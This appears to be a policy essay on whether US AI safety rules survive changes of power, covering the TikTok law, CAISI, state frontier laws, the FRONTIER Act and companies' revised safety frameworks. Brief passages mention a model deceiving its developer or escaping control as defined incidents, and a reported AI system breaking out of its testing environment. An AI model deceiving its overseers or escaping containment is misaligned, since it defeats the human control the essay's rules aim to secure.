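Policy feedback is the effect of a policy on later politics. Paul Pierson described how it works in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993). A policy gives some people money or other resources, and with them a reason to organize in its defense. Retirees, for example, became a powerful lobby partly because Social Security gave them something to protect. A policy also leads people to make commitments that would be hard to reverse, such as building a factory or choosing a career. And it changes what officials and voters know and expect.

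Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) explains why some reforms last after the politicians who passed them have moved on. One of its examples of a lasting reform is airline deregulation. For forty years the Civil Aeronautics Board had decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. In 1978 Congress voted by large majorities in both parties to phase out those controls, and the board closed at the end of 1984. By then airlines had reorganized their routes around hub airports, and new low-fare airlines had entered the market. Going back would have been costly for them, and there was no longer an agency to run the old system.

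The Tax Reform Act of 1986 had support from both parties, but Congress later undid much of it. The act cut the top income tax rate from 50% to 28% and made up the lost revenue by closing tax breaks. Few businesses had to make large investments that depended on those breaks staying closed, and the congressional committees and lobbyists that had produced the old breaks were still in place. Congress raised the top rate to 31% in 1990 and 39.6% in 1993, and kept adding new breaks.

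Both laws began with broad support, so their original votes can't explain why only one lasted. Investment doesn't always protect a law, however, and it didn't protect the clean energy credits. Patashnik's later book, *Countermobilization* (2023), covers another form of feedback, in which policies provoke their opponents into organizing.

*Persistent Unilateral Action* argues that an executive action can also gain defenders. In 2012 Obama's administration began letting people who had come to the country illegally as children apply for protection from deportation and for work permits. The program was created by a department memo, which should have been easy for a later administration to withdraw. Trump's administration tried in 2017, but by then hundreds of thousands of people had come to depend on the program. In 2020 the Supreme Court blocked the attempt, partly because officials had not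 properly considered how much those people relied on the program.

For AI safety, the form of a rule could matter as much as its strictness. A duty to send test results to a federal office requires little investment, and companies save money as soon as it ends. Requiring companies to hire outside evaluators, by contrast, would create businesses that depend on the rule. Insurers might start using the evaluators' reports to set prices, and AI companies that had already paid for testing might not want cheaper rivals to skip it. Nuclear operators had a similar reason to keep federal licensing. These interests would take time to form, so even a well-designed AI law would be vulnerable in its first few years.

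### What it takes to undo each kind of rule

The table ranks six kinds of rule from the easiest to the hardest for a new federal government to undo.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Company promise | The company | Drops or rewrites it |
| Agency guidance | The agency that issued it | Publishes a withdrawal |
| Executive order | The president | Signs a new order |
| Appropriation | Congress | Leaves the money out of the next spending law, or cancels it |
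| Federal statute | Congress and the president, or a court | Pass a new law, or strike down the old one |
| State law | The state, Congress or a court | Repeal it, preempt it or strike it down |

A company can drop a promise at any time, whoever is in power. A new government can't revoke the promise, but it can stop asking for it or press the company to abandon it.

Agency guidance explains how officials interpret a law. An agency can usually withdraw it without asking the public first, although the 2020 ruling shows that courts sometimes object. A formal regulation is harder to undo because the agency has to publish a proposal, consider comments and give reasons that will stand up in court, which often takes more than a year.

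Presidents can repeatedly revoke and restore executive orders and similar directives. Reagan introduced a rule against foreign aid to groups that provide or promote abortions, and presidents have revoked or restored it at every change of party in the White House since 1993.

Most agencies need new money from Congress every year, so an AI testing office could lose its budget if Congress left it out of the next spending law. A president can also ask Congress to cancel money it has already approved, which requires a simple majority in each chamber within 45 days. Congress canceled about $9 billion for foreign aid and public broadcasting this way in July 2025.

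Repealing a federal statute normally takes majorities in both chambers, the president's signature, and 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Certain budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, but every provision has to be mainly about taxes or spending. Republicans used such a bill to cut clean energy tax credits. A requirement to test AI models costs the government very little, so its opponents would probably need 60 votes to repeal it. That makes it better protected than a subsidy, at least against repeal.

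State laws rank as the hardest to undo because a new president and Congress can't repeal them. Congress can preempt them, but only by passing a statute, and an executive order can't override them by itself. A change of control in Washington also leaves the state's own legislature in place. The ranking would be different for a change of control within the state, where one party often controls the whole government and can repeal a law in weeks.

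A court can make a rule harder to drop. In 2019 Musical.ly, which became TikTok, accepted a judge-enforced settlement, called a consent decree, over its collection of data on children under 13. In 2026 the Justice Department asked to end the decree, but the judge said he wouldn't do so just because the department wanted him to, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*.

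### TikTok: a statute the president suspended

The video app TikTok belonged to ByteDance, a Chinese company, and politicians in both parties feared that China could use it to collect Americans' data or spread propaganda. Trump tried to ban it by executive order in 2020. Courts blocked the ban, and Joe Biden revoked the order the next year.

In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to US app stores and web hosting. The vote was 360 to 58 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate (Rozenshtein, 2025, *The TikTok ban that wasn't*). Both votes were on larger packages, and the Senate's included $95 billion in foreign aid, so they slightly overstate support for the TikTok law. But the House had passed a standalone TikTok bill in March, by 352 to 65.

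Congress tried to make the TikTok law work without much help from the president. Any app store or hosting company that kept serving TikTok would face a penalty of $5,000 per American user. TikTok had 170 million American users, so one company could owe up to $850 billion.

Support for a TikTok ban was already falling when the law passed. Pew found that the share of Americans in favor fell from 50% in March 2023 to 32% in the summer of 2024, with declines in both parties. ChinaFile's *Tick Tock for TikTok* (2024) noted before the election that Trump had also changed his mind, and Sherman (2026) counts saving the app among Trump's campaign promises.

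On January 17, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. Biden's administration, which had three days left in office, said it wouldn't enforce it, according to Techdirt's *SCOTUS* (2025). Events then moved quickly:

- January 19, 2025: The law takes effect. Apple and Google remove TikTok from their stores, and Oracle and Akamai stop hosting it. About 12 hours later, Oracle and Akamai restore service, apparently after informal assurances from Trump's team.
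- January 20: Trump takes office and tells the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days.
- February: Attorney General Pam Bondi sends the companies a letter saying they are not liable. Apple and Google put TikTok back in their stores.
- April to September: Trump extends the pause four times. The last extension runs until January 23, 2026, as CBS News reported.
- September 25: Trump certifies that a planned deal will satisfy the law.
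- January 22, 2026: TikTok announces a new American joint venture. Its main investors are Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati firm MGX, which Chander (2026), in *How to Make Sense of Trump’s TikTok Deal*, had named as the expected buyers.

The TikTok law allowed one 90-day extension, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was under way. Trump did not certify this in January 2025, and the joint venture came 368 days after the law took effect. According to Lawfare, the administration justified the delay by claiming broad power over foreign relations. Center for American Progress' *The TikTok Deal Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* (2026) calls the pauses in enforcement illegal. That seems right for most of the year, since the law's terms did not allow them.

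Nobody was in a good position to stop the president. Rozenshtein explains that private plaintiffs generally can't make the government prosecute someone else, so the courts were unlikely to intervene. Congress could have objected but showed no interest in doing so. The companies remained at risk because a promise not to enforce a law doesn't change the law. Akamai told investors there was "no assurance that we will not be exposed to liability". Federal civil penalties generally have a five-year time limit, so the president who takes office in January 2029 could still pursue some of them. In the meantime, Rozenshtein argues, Trump could use the threat of enforcement to pressure the companies over anything else he wanted.

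The TikTok law did get ByteDance to give up most of its American business, which the company would hardly have done without the threat of a ban. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) puts ByteDance's remaining stake at less than 20%, as the law requires. But the law also forbids any "operational relationship" with the old owner, including cooperation on the algorithm that chooses what users see, according to the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*. Congress had let the president decide whether a sale met these conditions, and the president who made that decision had campaigned to save the app.

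Government lawyers also later reinterpreted an older law that bans TikTok from government devices, along with any successor app from ByteDance or a company it owns. In July 2026, according to Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026), they decided the administration could use the app again. Techdirt objected that the ban is still in force and that ByteDance keeps a 19.9% stake. The lawyers may have a case, since a minority stake arguably isn't ownership, but their decision changed the law's effect without a vote.

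Repealing the TikTok law would have taken 60 votes in the Senate, but the president could suspend it with one signature. A statute that only the Justice Department can enforce is about as fragile as an executive order under a president who opposes it. Its one advantage is that the next president can start enforcing it again without going back to Congress.

A president might have less to gain from suspending a law on frontier models than from suspending the TikTok law, because TikTok's users stood to lose an app they opened every day. But few people would notice if safety tests stopped, so few would complain. Congress could reduce that risk by letting state attorneys general or injured people sue, so that enforcement wouldn't depend on one federal department. AI companies would fight such a provision harder than almost anything else in the bill, and supporters might have to give it up to get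 the votes.

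## What changes of power have done to American AI safety rules

When Trump began his second term in January 2025, no federal statute required AI companies to test their models for danger. The federal government relied instead on an executive order, an office inside the Commerce Department and voluntary agreements that companies had signed, all of which a new administration could undo without Congress. Trump revoked the order on his first day, but the office remained.

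### Biden's executive order

Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Its main safety rule applied to companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time. They had to tell the government what they were training, how they protected it from theft, and how it performed when testers tried to make it do harm. Biden based this rule on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in an emergency, because Congress had passed no AI law he could use.

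The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which lasted less than 15 months. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation that would have been harder to revoke than the order and would have required the companies it covered to report quarterly, but didn't finish it before Biden left office.

Some of Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI survived in a new form. In April 2025 Trump's budget office replaced the Biden-era guidance to federal agencies. Agencies still had to appoint chief AI officers and test AI before using it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. The label for these systems changed from "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" to "high-impact". The rules bound agencies rather than AI developers, so developers had less reason to lobby against them.

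### The AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in late 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their new models before release. Because no statute had created the institute, more than 60 companies and other organizations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress that October to make it permanent, but Congress didn't act.

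In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had been a pretext for censorship and regulation, and he also told the center to resist foreign rules that might burden American companies. But he kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. That September the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones.

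The center fared much better than the vaccine committee, although neither had strong legal protection against the official in charge of it. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. distrusted the committee's work, while Trump's officials had uses for a team that could tell whether a model would help an attacker. AI companies also liked the testing, which was voluntary and done by government experts. They would have been less supportive of an office that could block a release.

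Congress still hasn't passed a law establishing CAISI. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have done so and let the commerce secretary choose its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The narrower bill they introduced in July doesn't mention CAISI.

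### State laws and their Democratic governors

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both passed easily and require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

| Law | Senate vote | Senate seats held by Democrats | Assembly vote | Assembly seats held by Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | 58–1 | 41 of 63 | 119–22 | 103 of 150 |
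| SB 53, September 2025 | 29–8 | 30 of 40 | 59–7 | 60 of 80 |

In New York, at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican Assembly members must have voted for the bill, because there weren't enough Democrats to account for all the yes votes. In California, Democrats could have cast every yes vote, but only seven Assembly members voted no, so most of the chamber's 20 or so Republicans must have abstained or voted yes.

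Democratic governors have weakened these laws more than Republicans in Washington have. In California, Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut a model down. SB 53 is its milder successor. In New York, Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to replace much of it with language from California's law. The original would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The agreed version dropped that ban, cut the maximum fine to $3 million and delayed the start date to January 2027.

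Illinois joined them in the spring of 2026, when its legislature passed a frontier safety bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The three states' laws have survived a change of power in Washington, but none of the states has had a Republican governor since its law passed, so none of the laws has been tested by a change of power in its own state.

### Attempts to override the states

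Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress throughout 2025 and 2026 but did not pass a statute preempting state AI laws. The Senate voted 99–1 against the first attempt in July 2025. That fall, Trump and Republican leaders tried to attach a similar ban to the annual defense bill, which Congress always passes, but they gave up in December. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, called the measure "controversial" and said the two sides were "kind of dug in".

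Trump's order against state AI laws, signed that same month, directed officials to draft a preemption bill for Congress, and the White House published its proposal in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child protection, control of their own use of AI, and their zoning powers, including the power to refuse a data center. They would lose the power to regulate how companies develop AI, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". California, for example, could not require an AI company to publish a safety plan.

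### The administration's turn in 2026

In early June 2026 Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. One of the models, Claude Fable 5, had been on general release for three days. Anthropic restored both on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

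Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice. That seems fair, because a company that has seen officials pull a rival's product has good reason to get their agreement first, even if the order calls this voluntary. But it is unlike the licensing of nuclear reactors, where a company can read the standards it has to meet and challenge a refusal in court. Officials were still keeping the details of the AI framework from the public in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

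Trump still does not support an AI safety law. In September he called warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In the same post he boasted of the "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power the government already had over AI companies. These positions are consistent if he objects to Congress setting the terms.

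This was the biggest change in federal AI safety policy since Biden's order ended, and it happened without a change of power, so studies of what happens to rules when the other party takes power would not have covered it. The new arrangement is at least as fragile as Biden's order, since a president could drop it without revoking anything and the public might not notice for months.

### The FRONTIER Act's safety duties

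Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the House in July 2026. It would replace informal pressure with fixed legal duties and require more of larger developers. Revenue and spending in the table are totals over the previous three years.

| Developer | Who counts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, including its risk assessments; tell the government about serious incidents within 72 hours |
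| Large | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an auditor each year to check that it does; report regularly on risks from models it uses internally |
| Very large | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed evaluator to judge, at least every six months, whether its safety measures are good enough |

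A serious incident could be the theft of a model, a loss of control over it, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. That incident must involve a weapon, a crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control.

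An auditor could approve a company that faithfully follows a weak plan, while the evaluator would have to say that the plan is weak. But the standard is lenient, because safety measures are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A company that expects large enough benefits could therefore justify a good deal of risk.

Companies could release models without permission, but the commerce secretary could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", first for up to 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods. The developer could demand a hearing on the first order and challenge a final one in court. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

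These emergency orders would also become the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If that was the reason for the action against Anthropic, the bill would make the same action unenforceable. Officials could try to get around this by giving another reason, such as espionage.

As with the TikTok law, a hostile administration could disable much of this system. An undersecretary of commerce, appointed by the secretary without a Senate vote, would run it. The duty to hire an evaluator would begin a year after the undersecretary first licensed one with room for clients, so it would never begin if the undersecretary licensed none. The undersecretary could also raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to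 cover them.

State attorneys general could sue companies that broke the rules, which is the protection the TikTok law lacked. But they would first have to opt in, under procedures that the undersecretary is allowed but not required to write. A federal lawsuit over the same violations would also put state lawsuits on hold, so an administration that wanted to protect a company could file its own case and settle it cheaply.

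### What the act would do to state laws

The June draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft would in effect have turned the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal ones. The text introduced in July has no end date, although Roll Call's September description of the bill still gave the three-year limit.

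The July version seems narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and evaluations, and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, set rules for their own purchases, and apply general laws such as negligence law. California's protections for employees who report dangers would probably survive because they fall outside those three areas.

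But safety plans and incident reports are the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A state might argue that a duty already in its law isn't "new", a word the bill doesn't define, but the sponsors say they want a single national standard. The July bill would replace a broad, temporary loss of state power with a narrower, permanent one.

The bill's timing would repeat a mistake Congress made with genetically modified food. Preemption would begin as soon as the president signed the bill, but companies wouldn't need a federal safety plan or audit for another year, and the government would have six months to set up a system for receiving incident reports. The duties California already imposes on companies could lapse in the meantime.

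### Supporters and opponents

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) gives their reasons, which differ even within the same party. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, liked that the bill spared startups. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation a "four-alarm fire" and the bill "not perfect". A month later he was trying to add rules on containing models during tests, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

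The House Democratic Commission on AI rejected the June draft within hours, according to DLA Piper, and industry, civil society and labor groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The research group LawAI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Some of these critics may prefer the July version, but Roll Call reported in September that preemption still made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, nevertheless cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI.

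The Republican leadership opposed the whole idea. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium on development would make the country lose its lead over China. The FRONTIER Act contains no moratorium, so Johnson was either criticizing a different proposal or treating any safety law as a slowdown.

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23, the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but House leaders hadn't brought any of them to the floor, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. By early December the House still hadn't voted on the FRONTIER Act. If it doesn't become law before the new Congress meets on January 3, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

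### The vote arithmetic after the midterms

From January, Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach the floor in both chambers. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cited an Associated Press count in which Democrats took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans. Added to the 47 Senate seats they already held and the 215 House seats they won in 2024, those gains make at least 54 senators and 240 representatives. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), published the same morning, said Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives.

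Both counts came before the last races were settled, so the table uses them as the low and high ends of a range. It assumes that every member votes and that every Democrat votes yes.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 240 to 261 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 54 to 56 | 4 to 6 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 240 to 261 | 29 to 50 |
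| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 54 to 56 | 11 to 13 |

Finding four to six Republican senators is difficult but possible. Josh Hawley already has a bill with Richard Blumenthal that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control. Thune and Ted Cruz have been working on a lighter bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, though Thune wasn't sure it would advance. Thom Tillis, who rejected Trump's talk of a hoax, is retiring.

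An override looks out of reach for now. It would take about a sixth to a quarter of the remaining House Republicans. In the Senate, it would take exactly a quarter of the remaining Republicans if the high count is right, and more if the low count is. In Mathur's June count for NOTUS, fewer than 15% of the Republicans she could classify were generally critical of AI. Congress overrode only one of the ten vetoes in Trump's first term, on a defense bill, which suggests that AI rules would have the best chance inside a bill Congress feels it has to pass. Republicans tried the same approach when they sought to put preemption in a defense bill.

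Democrats can now hold hearings, demand documents, bargain over agency budgets and reject nominees in the Senate without Republican votes. Newsroom America reports that Senator Ed Markey joked about issuing a huge number of subpoenas. Democrats could at least find out how the administration decides which models may go on sale.

### Will Congress pass a strong law in 2027?

Hashim expects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of the year, with mandatory testing, government approval of the most powerful models, and narrower preemption. He argues that Democrats have less need to compromise, that defeat will embolden Republicans to defy Trump, and that AI companies will soften their opposition because they expect a Democratic president in 2029. He thinks even Trump might sign the law, perhaps after replacing the advisers he blames for losing.

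The argument is strongest for the House, where Democrats can pass whatever they agree on. In the Senate, each provision that strengthens a bill risks losing one of the few Republican votes it needs. Narrower preemption would please Maria Cantwell, who opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is weak and, as the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, is likely to become its chair. But preemption is much of what the industry and many Republicans want from a federal law.

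Losing seats may not make Republicans more willing to defy Trump. The party tends to lose its most competitive seats first, so the remaining members may worry more about a Trump-endorsed primary challenger than about swing voters. Mike Castle, a Republican congressman from Delaware, voted for a climate bill in 2009 and lost a Senate primary the next year.

Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, stresses that Trump keeps his veto over any federal AI law. He has shown that he will restrict a model when he wants to, so a bill that confirmed his administration's powers might appeal to him. But the FRONTIER Act would also require the administration to follow a procedure with hearings and judges when using those powers, and a stronger version would presumably give him more duties.

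Democrats could also wait for a president of their own party. On December 1, Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that the party can't put off AI guardrails until 2028. Waiting would avoid a bad bargain on preemption, but it would leave two years of rapid AI development to be governed by state laws and private arrangements between companies and officials.

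A modest law on transparency and incident reporting seems possible in 2027, especially if it overrides some state laws. A government approval system seems unlikely within a few months unless an accident changes Trump's mind. He changed policy abruptly in June 2026, though, so forecasts that assume he will be consistent are unreliable.

### What the research predicts

The revocation of Biden's order is consistent with Thrower's findings on changes of party in the White House. CAISI's survival fits the research on policy feedback, since both the companies and the new officials had found a use for it.

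State laws have held up as well as the ranking of instruments would suggest, partly because preemption is legally difficult. Republicans also had the majorities to override these laws but repeatedly failed to agree on doing so, partly because some of them wanted to protect laws in their own states. Those Republicans might not oppose a bill that overrides only frontier safety laws, since the best-known ones come from Democratic states and few Republican senators represent a state that has one.

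A law passed in 2027 would come from divided government. In Maltzman and Shipan's data, Congress amended such laws sooner than those passed under unified government, and the FRONTIER Act has many provisions Congress could amend, such as its computing threshold. But licensed evaluators and companies that valued a single national standard would have reason to defend the law.

Those defenders might not have time to organize. If Trump signed the bill at the end of March 2027, the undersecretary would have until late September to write the licensing rules. If the first license were issued at the end of 2027, the largest companies would have until the end of 2028 to hire an evaluator, about three weeks before the next president takes office on January 20, 2029.

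## What political change does to AI companies' voluntary commitments

Until a federal safety law takes effect, the public will rely on state laws and the companies' own promises. Whether those promises outlast a change of power depends largely on why the companies made them.

### Why companies promise more than the law requires

A company might hope that a promise will make a law look unnecessary. It might want to reassure its customers, or employees who could easily work for a rival. It might want contracts or lenient treatment from the government. Or its leaders might simply believe that the safeguard is right. A company that weighed all of these would keep a promise as long as

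R + T + F + V > C

R is what the company expects to save by avoiding regulation, which is the cost of a law multiplied by how much the promise lowers the chance that the law passes. T is the value of customers' and employees' trust, F is the value of the government's favor, and V is the value the company's leaders put on safety for its own sake. C is the cost of keeping the promise, including business lost to rivals that promised less.

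Suppose a promise costs a company $60 million a year and earns it $30 million in trust, while F and V are zero. A law would cost the company $500 million, and the promise makes that law 10 percentage points less likely, so R is $50 million. The benefits total $80 million, which is more than the cost, so the company keeps the promise. If a new government has no interest in regulation, the promise might make the law only 2 points less likely. R then falls to $10 million, the benefits fall to $40 million, and the company drops the promise. The company would also drop the promise under the old government if competition raised the cost to $90 million, and outsiders would see the same broken promise in both cases.

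A change of power directly affects R and F, so each motive predicts something different.

| Main motive | If the party in power stops asking for the promise | If a party that demands more takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Forestalling regulation | Promises weaken | New promises, plus lobbying against strict laws |
| Reassuring customers and staff | Little change | Little change |
| Winning government favor | Old promises disappear or get new names | Promises that suit the new government |
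| Conviction | Promises stay, and the company still asks for rules | The company supports binding rules, even costly ones |

### How far companies kept the 2023 commitments

Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Their promises included attacking their own models to find dangers (known as red-teaming), sharing information about risks, protecting the files that contain a trained model, reporting publicly on what their models can do, and working on watermarks for AI-made images and sound. The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force.

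*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by December 31, 2024. Two researchers made each of the 480 judgments separately. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple came last at 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%.

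Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the companies' individual scores average 17%.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they had signed testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company with excellent security that keeps the details secret gets a zero. Other scores are too generous. The average for watermarking was 92%, largely because companies that make no images or sound passed automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a good step even if the company did something that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the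 detection of child abuse.

The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show whether the promises changed how companies behaved. A company that already tested its models could sign and carry on as before. The scoring period ended 20 days before Trump took office, which makes the scores a good baseline. Anyone who repeated the exercise with the same 30 indicators could see which promises had weakened since.

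### The page that disappeared

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally withdrew the companies' commitments. In March 2025 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, noticed that Anthropic had removed them from its website. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company still intended to honor them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

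Anthropic may have removed the commitments from its website to win government favor, since it could keep the practices while no longer advertising its deal with Biden. It may also have just been tidying the site. Either way, the removal is weak evidence that safety work changed, but it shows how easily a company can make a promise less visible and therefore harder for outsiders to check.

### Three safety policies, one escape clause

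At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made a more specific promise to a group of governments. Each would publish a safety framework that set thresholds for severe risks. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs, while Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft by the deadline. Publication is easy to check, but nobody can tell whether a company would stop until one of its models crosses a threshold.

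All three leading companies have since rewritten their frameworks.

| Company | Earlier policy | Changed clause |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2024: protections for models that reach dangerous levels of capability | February 2025: adopting them "may depend on" whether other organizations adopt similar ones |
| OpenAI | 2023: no further development of a model whose risk stays "critical" after safeguards | April 2025: if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" |
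| Anthropic | 2024: a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" | February 2026: on its recommendations for the whole industry, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |

OpenAI attached conditions to its clause. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic's change attracted the most criticism because its old promise was the firmest. The original 2023 policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps a promise to delay in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace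 of AI progress:

- Anthropic is about to have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic would have no duty to delay if one careless competitor were close behind, because it wouldn't have a clear lead and its competitors wouldn't all be safe. That is arguably the most likely situation, and the one in which a pause would hurt the company most. The lack of a duty in this case is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which made no exception for what competitors do.

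Anthropic did take on new duties. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers the most capable models and Anthropic has cut important material from the public version. Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress, though it calls these "not hard commitments". Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has kept changing, reaching version 3.4 by July 8.

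### Was it politics or competition?

Competition is the more direct cause of these changes. All three clauses concern what rivals do, and none refers to who is president. Firstpost reported that Anthropic told Business Insider its decision was due to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Even before the 2024 election, a note in Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

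Politics had a less direct effect. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for changing its policy: tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, and there was an "anti-regulatory political climate". When it wrote the first policy in 2023, Anthropic hoped governments would be helping to coordinate safeguards by the time models became this capable. A law that bound every developer would have made the promise easier to keep, because Anthropic's rivals would have had to slow down too.

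The timing is also evidence against the idea that Anthropic was simply seeking Trump's favor. It dropped its pledge 13 months after he took office. Three days later, he ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology because it had refused to lift its limits on military use, according to Majumdar and Camino Gonzalez (2026), in *Trump bans AI firm Anthropic from federal agencies*. So in the same week that Anthropic gave up a promise that might have put it behind competitors, it lost government business by keeping another. It can't have kept that promise to please Trump, though it may have done so from conviction or to keep the trust of its staff and customers.

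Google is a more ambiguous case. It revised its framework on February 4, 2025, two weeks after the inauguration, and on the same day dropped an older pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Google cited global competition for leadership in AI as a reason. But the framework was due for the Paris summit the following week, so the date alone doesn't show that Trump's return influenced the revision.

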